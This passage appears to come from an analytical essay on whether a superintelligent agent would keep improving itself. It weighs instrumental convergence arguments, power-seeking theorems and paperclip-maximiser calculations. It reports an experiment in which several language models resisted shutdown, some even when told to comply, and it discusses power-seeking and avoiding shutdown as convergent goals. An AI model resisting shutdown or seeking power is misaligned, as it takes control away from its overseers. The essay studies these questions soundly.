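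The bigger gap is in the third step, which leaves out the cost. Omohundro can omit it because he says the system will perform better "forever", and a gain that lasts forever outweighs any one-time cost. A system with a limited future, or one that cares less about later results, has to weigh the gain against the cost. Omohundro supports his case with the human self-improvement industry, then worth $8 billion a year, but people who buy self-help books eventually stop and spend their money on other things.

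An earlier paper, Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), hints at the missing comparison between an ability's value and the resources it requires. It describes a drive to efficiency that governs even which memories and theorems a system keeps. A system that economises on memories could also decide against a new ability that would use more resources than it was worth.

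### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom expects many kinds of agent to seek cognitive enhancement, but he allows that an agent might prefer less intelligence if gaining more took time and effort, or required more storage and processing. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for expertise of its own. Others might have final goals that involve not knowing certain things, or might do better in negotiations if they were known to be ignorant.

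Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an agent that gives up intelligence. As a larva, it swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself for life. It no longer has much information to process, so it digests part of its own brain.

A sea squirt needs a brain to swim, but much less of one once it settles on a rock. A superintelligence might reach a similar point if it had solved all the hard problems in the way of its goal and had only routine work left. It could then run its factories with a much simpler mind. But it would need to be confident that no hard problem would turn up later, which would be difficult for an agent with rivals or a long future.

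Bostrom thinks the incentive to improve is strongest for an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future as it liked, so it would value cognitive enhancement very highly. This is a strong reason to become superintelligent but a weaker one to keep improving afterwards, because an agent that already has a decisive advantage no longer needs to gain one.

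Another of Bostrom's arguments does apply afterwards. A superintelligence without serious rivals could build spacecraft that copy themselves, and after building the first one it could reach much of the observable universe with few further resources of its own. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra matter to build computers that worked out better ways of arranging that planet. Bostrom thinks this could go on indefinitely despite steeply declining returns, because the effort required would keep falling too. He allows that an agent might still choose not to develop a technology if it foresaw no use for it, or if it discounted the future so heavily that the investment wasn't worthwhile.

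### A paperclip maximiser with 100 days

Suppose a paperclip maximiser has 100 days to work and makes one clip a day. It can also upgrade itself, but each upgrade takes four days, during which it makes no clips. The first upgrade multiplies its daily output by 1.5, the second by 1.25, and the third by 1.125, with the percentage gain continuing to halve each time.

| Upgrades made first | Days left for making clips | Clips per day | Total clips |
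|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 96 | 1.5 | 144 |
| 2 | 92 | 1.875 | 172.5 |
| 3 | 88 | 2.109 | 185.6 |
| 4 | 84 | 2.241 | 188.3 |
| 5 | 80 | 2.311 | 184.9 |

The agent makes four upgrades and stops. A fifth would still make it more capable but would leave it with about three fewer clips.

The agent can work out when to stop upgrading without calculating every total. If T days remain and the next upgrade takes 4 days and raises output by a fraction g, upgrading first produces (T − 4) × (1 + g) days' worth of clips at the present rate, while starting now produces T days' worth. The upgrade is worthwhile if g is greater than 4 / (T − 4). With 88 days left, the agent needs a gain of about 4.8%, and the fourth upgrade offers 6.25%. With 84 days left, it needs 5%, but the fifth upgrade offers only 3.1%, so it should stop after the fourth.

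Now suppose that every upgrade multiplies output by 1.5, with no decline. The total after n upgrades is (100 − 4n) × 1.5^n, which peaks at about 89,800 clips with 22 or 23 upgrades. The agent would spend at least 88 of its 100 days upgrading itself and make all of its clips in the remaining days.

The two agents have the same goal and deadline, and differ only in how much each upgrade adds. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls this the returns on cognitive reinvestment and identifies it as the key issue for Good's intelligence explosion.

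More time also leads to more upgrades, but the effect is small if the gains keep halving. With 1,000 days the agent makes seven upgrades, with 10,000 days eleven, and with a million days (about 2,700 years) seventeen. These upgrades can never take it past about 2.38 clips a day, and the first four bring it to 94% of that.

### Discounting instead of a deadline

An agent with no deadline might still value a clip 1% less for each day it has to wait. Four days of delay then reduce the value of everything it will make to 0.99⁴, or about 96%, so an upgrade has to add more than 4.1% to be worthwhile. If the gains halve each time, the agent again stops after four upgrades. If it discounts by only 0.1% a day, it stops after seven, the same number as with a deadline of 1,000 days.

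As a deadline approaches, the agent requires a larger gain from each upgrade. With a constant discount rate, however, it requires the same 4.1% in a thousand years as it does today. It stops only because the upgrades get worse, and it would start again if someone offered it a better one. Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent that discounts the future while it spreads through space. This agent has as much reason to keep expanding as before, however distant in time the new resources are. The resources it would use to send the next spacecraft are equally far in the future, so it discounts both by about the same amount.

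Discounting also won't stop an agent from upgrading if the returns are high enough. If each upgrade adds 50% and the agent discounts by 1% a day, then a four-day upgrade multiplies the value of its future by 1.5 × 0.96, or 1.44, so it is always better off upgrading once more before it starts making clips. It would prefer to start right away only if it discounted by more than about 9.6% a day.

The risk of destruction has the same effect as discounting. If an agent has a 1% chance of being destroyed each day, it should choose as if it discounted tomorrow's clips by 1%, because it has only a 99% chance of being there to make them. A superintelligence would probably be good at reducing such risks. This would lengthen its expected future, so upgrades that were not worth making before could become worthwhile.

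### The agent that never starts

If an agent has no deadline, doesn't discount future clips and faces no risk, even tiny upgrades look worthwhile. An agent that could make 2.38 clips a day gives up fewer than ten by spending four days on an upgrade. If the upgrade raises output by one part in a million, the agent makes up the loss in about 11,000 years and stays ahead after that. The same reasoning applies to every later upgrade, so as long as another one is available, the agent keeps upgrading and never makes a clip.

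Every plan in which the agent eventually starts making clips produces infinitely many, so the agent can't rank these plans by their totals. It could instead prefer whichever plan moves ahead in the number of clips made and stays ahead. By that standard, making 101 upgrades before starting is better than making 100, 102 is better still, and so on, so no plan is best. Upgrading forever is worse than any of them because it produces no clips. The agent could still get clips made by picking a starting date, or by flipping a coin after each upgrade to decide whether to start, though a slightly later date would have been better than any it picked.

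A related problem, the procrastination paradox, affects agents that gain nothing by waiting. Yudkowsky described it in 2013. Imagine an endless series of agents, each of which builds the next, and a button that one of them has to press. It doesn't matter which agent presses it or when. Each agent follows a sensible-looking rule: if it can prove that a later agent will press the button, it leaves the button alone, and otherwise it presses. The first agent reasons like this:

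1. My successor will follow the same rule.
2. So my successor will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will.
3. I trust my successor's proofs, because it reasons in the same way as I do.
4. In either case someone will press the button after me, so I needn't.

Every later agent can reason in the same way, and nobody presses the button, so each agent has proved something false. Each one trusts a later agent to act, but no agent ever has a reason to act itself, so nothing makes the proofs true.

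The paradox came out of work on how an agent could rely on more capable versions of itself. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces a paper on this subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Fallenstein had found that the paradox also arises in one model of agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. A forum post, *Vingean Reflection*, describes a proposed design for self-improving agents that is willing to put its goal off forever because it trusts its future self to achieve it. The post also names two designs that avoid this. One, model polymorphism, uses the fact that an agent and its successor act at different times.

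A real agent would probably escape both problems. If the series of agents has to end, the last one can't prove that a later agent will press the button, so it presses the button itself if no earlier agent has. Upgrades also run out, and some risk of destruction always remains. But the argument that capability is useful for nearly every goal does not by itself establish when an agent should stop preparing and use the capability. Any workable design needs a rule for stopping, because without one an agent could, in the extreme case, improve itself forever and get nothing it wanted.

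### When is more thinking worth its cost?

In 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a general rule for how long an agent should think before it acts. The value of a computation is how much the agent expects it to improve the outcome, minus a penalty for the time or energy it uses. As *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) explains, the agent should carry out the computation with the highest value. If none has a positive value, it should stop thinking and act.

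In symbols, where b stands for the agent's present beliefs, c for a computation, b′ for the beliefs it would have afterwards and U(a | b) for the expected utility of action a:

value of c = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost of c

Each "max" picks out the best available action, and E is an average over the possible results of the computation.

Suppose the paperclip maximiser has to choose between two machines. Machine A will make 100 clips. Machine B will make either 140 or 40, with equal probability, for an average of 90. Without further thought, the agent chooses A and gets 100. If it first works out whether B will make 140 or 40, then half the time it will choose B and get 140, and half the time it will choose A and get 100, for an average of 120. The computation therefore gains the agent 20 clips on average. It should do the computation if the delay reduces output by 15 clips, but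 not if it reduces output by 25.

If B could make at most 95 clips, the computation would not help the agent, because it would choose A whatever the result. Bostrom notes that information has no value as a means if it will never affect a decision. An agent that wants knowledge only as a means therefore has no reason to learn everything. It might leave whole fields of mathematics unexplored because no result in them would change how it made paperclips.

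As an agent improves, it tends to give up more whenever it takes time off to think or upgrade itself. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) separates the cost of time from the quality of the decision, which is valid only under certain assumptions. The paperclip maximiser doesn't meet them. Spending four days on upgrading meant making four fewer clips at the beginning and nine fewer after four upgrades, because by then it could make more than two a day.

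An agent that looks only one upgrade ahead may also stop too early. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation on the assumption that the agent continues in the best way afterwards, so a step that is worthless alone can have value because of what it leads to. The same is true of upgrades. The fifth upgrade in the table adds only 3.1%, which isn't worth four days by itself. But if it let the agent make a sixth that added 50%, the agent would then have 76 days left at 3.47 clips a day and would make about 263 clips, compared with 188 if it stopped at four.

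Looking further ahead takes computation too, and so does deciding how far to look. An agent that tried to calculate the exact value of every thought would never finish. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a method, also from Russell and Wefald, that does part of this work in advance so that the agent can quickly estimate what a computation will be worth. It also defines bounded optimality, which applies to the whole program instead of each decision. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the best one that could run on its hardware for a given set of tasks. Such an agent would have no reason to change its program while its hardware and tasks remained the same. It might still want better hardware, and a different program might then be best.

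So an agent can use the rule to decide whether to stop, but only after estimating what the next improvements would bring. How quickly those returns fall is partly a question of fact.

### Do the returns fall?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that the returns to self-improvement probably fall fast enough to prevent an intelligence explosion. He starts from Bostrom's formula, in which the growth rate of intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further improvements. If a system's effort rises in proportion to its intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that the difficulty could also rise with intelligence, for example because the system finds the easy improvements first. If difficulty rises linearly with intelligence, growth settles to a steady rate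 and there is no explosion.

He then asks how a system could improve its predictions, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He treats prediction as Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior) and updates it as data comes in. This leaves four things to improve:

- The system could calculate its updates more accurately, but no calculation can be better than perfect.
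- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could adopt a better prior, but a prior is by definition what the system believes before it has any evidence, so it has no intelligent way to choose a better one.
- It could gather better data, but for that it has to interact with the world, and how hard that is depends on the world.

Benthall concludes that a system can't improve itself much by rewriting its own code, and would mainly need more hardware and data. He acknowledges that the argument is not decisive.

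The limits he describes are real, but he doesn't show how close a system would be to reaching them. An algorithm could be a thousand times faster than today's and still be well short of the best one possible. His point about priors is weaker for real reasoners, which can't consider every hypothesis at once. A physicist can improve her predictions by thinking of a new theory that fits the old data, and a better thinker would think of more such theories. An agent that wants capability can also buy computers and run experiments, in addition to improving its own code.

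The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised similar objections. He argued, among other things, that intelligence may have a fundamental limit, and that thinking faster doesn't make a mind smarter, since a dog that thought faster would still be a dog. Among the replies collected by Everitt and colleagues, Bostrom argues that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a human, and Kaj Sotala argues that an AI could also have more powerful mental representations and so surpass humans in the quality of its thought. If they are right, an AI could go well beyond human intelligence, which helps to show that a superintelligence is possible. Their arguments are weaker evidence about how much further a superintelligence could improve.

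Even if Benthall is right about growth, an agent could have good reason to keep improving itself for a very long time without anything like an explosion. Suppose each four-day upgrade adds half a clip to the paperclip maximiser's daily output, however many upgrades it has already made. This is steady growth of the kind he describes. With 100 days, the agent makes the most clips, 364, by upgrading 11 or 12 times. With 1,000 days, the best number is 124. In both cases it spends about half its time on upgrades.

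### Estimates from AI research

Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure these returns in AI development. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review the results in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The main quantity is r, the returns to research effort. If AI systems did all the research, each improvement in AI would also increase the supply of research labour. Progress would then slow down if r were below 1, because new ideas would get harder to find faster than the labour grew. It would continue at the same rate if r were exactly 1, and accelerate if r were above 1.

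Using historical data from three subfields of AI research, Ho and Whitfill estimated in 2025 that r lies between 1.2 and 1.9. Software improvements now double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r were the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates and nothing else slowed progress, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

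The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71, and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only one excludes values below 1. Chan and colleagues also explain why the estimates could be too high or too low. They could be too high because the data comes from years in which computing power grew quickly, and some of the progress credited to better software may have come from bigger computers. They could be too low because most of them ignore improvements made after a model's initial training. Computing power could also become a bottleneck. Nobody yet knows whether experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest AI systems, but if they do, the available data suggests that better software alone could not cause an explosion.

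These numbers describe research on today's systems. They are fairly good evidence that a near-future AI would find many upgrades worth making, but much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would already have made those upgrades. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches computational and physical limits, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then.

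### Cycle times and ceilings

Many models of self-improvement imply that capability would become infinite by a certain date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that this requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. If every round takes at least some minimum time, capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it never becomes infinite. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely, because training a model or designing a chip involves steps that nobody can shorten indefinitely.

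This also matters to the paperclip maximiser, which makes no clips while it upgrades. Suppose that the gains halve each time, as in the table, but that each upgrade also takes half as long as the one before: four days, then two, then one, and so on. All the upgrades together then take only eight days, and every one is worth making, although output never exceeds 2.38 clips a day. With 100 days, the agent makes about 219 clips. This is a small example of Bostrom's claim that improvement can continue despite steeply declining returns if the resources required decline too. But if every upgrade takes at least six hours, the agent stops after eight upgrades.

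Ord expects the process to level off for another reason: capability itself probably has a ceiling. He describes several possible ceilings. The highest is the limit of what any intelligence can do, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict some chaotic systems. The type of chip, type of algorithm or available training data might impose much lower ceilings. An intelligence explosion could therefore stop well short of perfect rationality.

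*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the difficulty of evaluation among the limits that critics have proposed. An agent has to test whether an upgrade works before relying on it, and testing also takes time.

An agent that reached one of the lower ceilings might not know it was a ceiling, or might suspect that a different type of chip or algorithm would take it further. It would then have to decide whether to search for one. Suppose a search takes 1,000 days and success would raise output by 1%. The search is worthwhile for an agent with a million days left if the chance of success is more than about one in ten, but with only 100,000 days left it isn't worthwhile even if success is certain.

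## Does usefulness for most goals predict what most agents do?

The calculations for the paperclip maximiser began with a known goal and a known series of upgrades. Nobody knows either for a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is meant to allow some predictions anyway. It holds that certain means will probably serve an agent's final goals, whatever those are.

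### Two claims in one thesis

Bostrom first claims that attaining certain things, including cognitive enhancement, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, and that this holds for many different goals in many different situations. He takes this as "implying" a second claim, that these things "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and argues that the second is much harder to establish.

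Gallow makes the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. Something is useful to an agent if having it would help the agent do more, but whether the agent should pursue it also depends on what it would have to give up, its chance of success and its alternatives. The paperclip maximiser turned down its fifth upgrade because of what it would have had to give up.

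Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that having extra options can't by itself lower the best result an agent could achieve, but acquiring them takes time and may change the environment or provoke a response.

The first claim is also somewhat vague. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Bostrom's wording suggests that it means raising the chance of achieving the goal, but doesn't specify what to compare that chance with. An upgrade might raise the chance compared with doing nothing but lower it compared with starting work at once. An agent deciding what to do needs the second comparison.

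### Agents with more than one goal

Thorstad separates the two claims mainly because agents have several goals and aren't always willing to pursue one at the expense of the rest. Money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

The same can happen with an upgrade. Suppose an agent wants paperclips but also cares about a forest, which it would have to clear to make room for new computers. With the computers, it could make 144 clips instead of 100. It would turn the upgrade down if the forest were worth 60 clips to it but accept if the forest were worth only 30, even though the computers are equally useful for making clips in both cases.

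A defender of the thesis could reply that an agent's goals form one utility function, and that capability would help with the forest too, for example by helping the agent prevent fires. An agent with more goals has more uses for capability but also more things that an upgrade might damage, and nobody can tell which effect is larger without knowing the goals and their weights.

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment that shows how much a competing instruction can matter. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only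 to 72% for Grok 4. Staying on was still just as useful for finishing the problems. Confusion may explain some of the resistance, since a team at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by telling them how to let the shutdown happen. The experiment covered a single task and tested resistance to shutdown rather than self-improvement.

Thorstad also points out that something's usefulness doesn't determine how much of it an agent will pursue. Most people want some money, but very few try to rule the world. Likewise, an agent could have good reason to make one upgrade but no reason to make a thousand, so a forecast of open-ended self-improvement needs an argument that the agent would keep upgrading.

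### Counting the goals that favour a move

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a fixed number of states. A reward function assigns each state a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. They then ask which first moves are best for most reward functions.

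A small decision tree shows how the counting works. The agent has two possible first moves:

- Left leads to outcome A.
- Right leads to a further choice between outcomes B, C and D.

Suppose both routes take the same time, the agent stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches, and it cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes without ties, and each outcome comes first in 6 of them. The agent should go left only if A is its favourite, so 6 rankings favour left and 18 favour right.

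The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes left the better move, exchanging the rewards of A and B gives a function that makes right better. Each function that favours left has its own partner that favours right, so right is the better move for at least half of the functions that differ only in which outcome gets which reward. Turner and colleagues show that this holds, under certain conditions, whenever the options available after one move include a copy of those available after the other. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised the minimum share from half to three-quarters for a small environment in which one outcome is shutdown.

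Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do on average across many reward functions. If the reward for each outcome is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, an agent that has gone left can expect a reward of 1/2, while one that has gone right can take the best of three outcomes, which averages 3/4. So in this tree, the move most rankings favour also gives the agent more power.

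These results depend on several assumptions:

- The number of states is finite, and the agent can always tell which one it is in.
- The agent already follows an optimal policy, which means that it makes the best possible choice in every state.
- Every way of exchanging rewards between states counts equally.
- The environment has enough symmetry for one set of options to contain a copy of another. The most widely applicable results also require an agent that doesn't discount the future.

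Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### What the theorems imply about self-improvement

The theorems assume an optimal policy, which makes them hard to apply to self-improvement. An agent that already makes the best choice in every state can't gain anything by thinking better. The theorems could cover buying extra computers if someone built a model with states for it, but their best-known application is to survival. Many models represent shutdown as a state with no exit, and avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions.

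An appendix on imperfect agents comes closer. In its example, an agent could reach any of five end states, but at first it knows nothing about its environment and moves at random. With rewards between 0 and 1 as before, its expected reward is 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the end states, and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. So an agent can gain power by improving its policy while its environment stays the same. But this agent never has to choose between learning and doing something else, so the result supports only the first half of Bostrom's thesis.

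Another appendix shows that the best move for most reward functions can be one that gives the agent less power. In its example, one move gives the agent a power of 3/4 and another gives it 2/3, but the second is best for two-thirds of reward functions.

An upgrade can be a detour in the same way. Suppose an agent can reach outcome B or C now, and could reach B, C or D if it upgraded first. D is the favourite in two of the six possible rankings. In the other four, the agent can already reach its favourite, and upgrading would only delay it. An agent that is even slightly impatient would skip the upgrade in those four, even though upgrading would give it more power.

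If an agent can reach k outcomes now and an upgrade would bring the total to m, the share of rankings of those outcomes that favour upgrading is (m − k) / m, as long as the delay from upgrading matters very little. If the upgrade would bring the total to 20, the share is 90% for an agent that can reach 2 of them now and 5% for one that can already reach 19. This counting predicts that most weak agents would upgrade, but it predicts much less about a superintelligence that can already do nearly everything an upgrade would allow.

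It is also unclear whether upgrading keeps more options open than refusing. An upgrade uses resources and may be impossible to undo. An agent that turns one down can often still upgrade later. The case for upgrading at once is stronger if the opportunity will disappear.

The result about avoiding shutdown is compatible with agents settling. Turner and colleagues prove that agents that don't discount the future tend not to stay for ever in any one state picked in advance. In their example, a robot could idle in the centre of a room. Most reward functions would lead it to end up somewhere else, but it might well idle there. In the tree above, every agent goes to its favourite outcome and stays.

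### What counts as a separate outcome?

Thorstad objects that the count depends on how we divide the outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

In the small tree, this amounts to splitting outcome A into ten versions. Ten of the 13 outcomes are now on the left, so the share of rankings that favour left rises from 25% to 77%. Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem can reply in two ways. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep and the next, in which case counting states was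 the wrong way to predict its behaviour.

The second reply is more plausible, and it also affects forecasts about self-improvement. Someone could conclude that most agents would end up in contemplation by counting every possible thought as a separate outcome, or that most would keep growing by counting every possible size of computer instead. The theorem is valid either way, but it doesn't determine which differences an agent would care about.

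Thorstad's other objection is that the count doesn't show which goals real agents are likely to have. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces someone who values robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options makes most of the possible swaps favour crime, without making him any more likely to be a criminal. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

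Training sometimes produces goals that nobody intended. Thorstad cites an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such mistakes to become less likely as systems train on broader data. The example suggests that an agent that developers reward for learning might come to value learning for its own sake, a possibility the convergence thesis doesn't cover. It would then seek more capability even when this did nothing for its other goals.

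### Gallow's random desires

Gallow asks what we should expect of a superintelligent agent if we know nothing about its desires. He assumes that we don't expect it to like any possible world more than another. He also assumes that it is as likely to like a world more than average as to like it less than average by the same amount, and that knowing how much it likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others.

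On these assumptions, if the agent faces a single choice between upgrading and not upgrading, the chance that it prefers to upgrade is exactly one half, because every set of desires that makes upgrading better has an equally likely mirror image that makes it worse. A particular agent can still have a clear preference. If its only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would prefer not to upgrade, because upgrading would delay the delivery.

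Gallow does find three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance, which he proves by also assuming that desires follow a normal distribution. He thinks this bias may count against cognitive enhancement, because the agent can't know in advance which choices it would make with a better mind.

The second bias is towards keeping its present desires. In his example, an agent that keeps its desires can later choose between two outcomes, while one that changes them ends up with a particular outcome. If each of these three possibilities is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent keeps its desires two-thirds of the time. This bias would count against an upgrade that might alter the agent's goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, disputes the related claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

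The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later, as in the small tree. This supports the case for self-improvement if a more capable agent would face more choices. But Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. With random desires, it will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices. So this bias doesn't always favour the agent's survival, and it needn't favour greater intelligence either.

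The size of these biases depends on how one samples the agent's desires. If the agent's liking for each of the four outcomes in the tree is independent of the others, and all four have the same chance of being its favourite, it goes right 75% of the time. If it always likes B, C and D equally, it goes right only 50% of the time, because it is then choosing between A and the other three as a group.

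Gallow's even odds also depend on letting agents care as much about how a result comes about as about the result itself. Among his random agents, disliking having upgraded is as common as liking it. This is a reasonable way to represent complete ignorance, but it poorly describes agents that people train to do a job. Gallow grants that training an agent for a task might well make it want to perform that task. His result shows that the convergence thesis can predict little on its own, but it gives no reason to expect half of all real superintelligences to refuse upgrades.

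### When convergence does predict behaviour

Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the thesis and tries to state it precisely. He also considers agents with random utility functions, but his assumptions are weaker than Gallow's. He assumes that no outcome has an advantage over another, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to the possible outcomes.

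Suppose an agent can choose between two positions, and in the first it could do everything it could do in the second, and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first gives it more control in every direction, so that it could do better whatever it wanted, the agent is almost certain to choose the first.

Tarsney's argument applies to self-improvement more directly than the theorems of Turner and colleagues do. He treats an improvement that lets an agent learn more from its evidence as a kind of free information. The agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have before, so it loses no options. I. J. Good proved a closely related result in the 1960s, that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney acknowledges that information is almost never literally free. He also assumes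 that the agent is certain its utilities won't change, which may not be true of an agent that is about to rebuild its own mind.

Suppose an agent can choose a risky upgrade, and there are three possible outcomes. At present, the agent can give any one of them a probability of 50%, with 25% for each of the others. After the upgrade, it could give any one of them 80%, with 10% for each of the others. If the upgrade had no drawbacks, every agent that preferred some outcomes to others would take it. But suppose the upgrade has a 25% chance of destroying the agent, which the agent considers as bad as the worst outcome, with a utility of 0.

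| Agent | Utility of the three outcomes | Expected utility without the upgrade | Expected utility with the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 |
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 |

The upgrade would give both agents the same abilities, but only the one that is hard to please takes the risk. The one that is easy to please already has a good chance of getting something it likes.

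Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes and two upgrades. One lets the agent rule out any outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes three outcomes and dislikes one prefers the first upgrade, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the second gives it a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second upgrade, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. So even if we knew that an agent would improve itself, we might not know which abilities it would improve.

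Tarsney argues that the convergence thesis is a better guide to what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find such power attractive unless they already expected to do very well or the drawbacks of seeking it were very large. The thesis predicts much less in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

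Even in the favourable case, the prediction that an agent will gain power is stronger than any prediction about what it will do afterwards. On Tarsney's definition, an agent that could already bring about any outcome with certainty would have no more power to gain, so the pursuit of power would give it no reason to improve itself further. A real agent could only approach that position, but the closer it came, the less power each upgrade could add.

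### What one needs to know about an agent's goals

To apply the thesis to a particular agent, we need a rough idea of all its goals and of how much of one it would give up for another. We also need to know which differences between outcomes matter to it. For example, the pi calculator would still have a use for more computing power long after an agent that wanted only the first million digits had finished.

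How much risk and delay an agent would accept for an upgrade also depends on how satisfied it is with what it can already achieve. It may also have an attitude toward self-improvement itself, as the content thinker does. Bostrom allows that a superintelligence without rivals could have a final value that required it to leave some technologies alone, or could have bound itself not to develop them. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should consider it equally likely to be averse to seeking power or attracted to it. This no longer applies if we know that the agent's developers trained it to avoid seeking power.

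We may be able to learn something about an agent's goals before it exists. Bostrom describes two ways of predicting an agent's behaviour besides convergence. If its designers are competent, we can look at the goal they intend to give it. If they copy a human mind, we can expect the agent to inherit some human motives, though copying and later enhancement could corrupt them. Both methods can fail, but they provide evidence about that particular agent's goals, which counting possible goals cannot do.

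## Does the goal have a point at which it is satisfied?

An agent that wants only the first million digits of pi can finish, and a faster computer would then seem to be of no use to it. Many human projects also have an end point. Someone who wants a shelf put up doesn't need to keep improving at carpentry once it is up. A superintelligence with a bounded goal might likewise improve itself only until it had what it wanted. But an agent can achieve its goal without being certain that it has, so it may keep working to make sure.

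### The agent that keeps checking

Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. It maximises expected utility, so after making the clips it still cares about the probability that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. It can use spare resources to test them repeatedly, and acquire more resources for further tests. Each test is less useful than the one before, but Bostrom expects the agent to continue unless some other action has a higher expected utility.

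Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with its clips. Success has a utility of 1. Each check, including any repairs, divides the chance of error by ten and lowers utility by 0.0005.

| Check | Chance of error before | Chance of error after | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.0085 |
| Second | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
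| Third | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.00009 | −0.00041 |

The agent checks twice and stops. If checks used no resources, every one would be worth making, so it would never stop. But even if each check used only a millionth as many resources, the agent would stop after eight.

It isn't obvious what downside another check would have for an agent that cares only about having 32 paperclips. The time and electricity that a check uses don't matter to it in themselves. A check has a downside if it might spoil the result, for example if there is a 1 in 2,000 chance of bending a clip, or if the designers wrote a penalty for using resources into the agent's utility function. People stop checking that the front door is locked because they have other things to do, but this agent has no other goals.

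After two checks, the remaining chance of error is 1 in 10,000, so no upgrade can raise the agent's chance of success by more than that, however capable it would become. It should refuse any upgrade that has a greater chance than that of ruining the clips. If an upgrade had no downside, though, the agent would accept it for the slightest gain in certainty. It might also need a better mind to find some of its errors. For example, if it has misunderstood what counts as a paperclip, it will probably make the same mistake in every check.

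### One unfinished goal is enough

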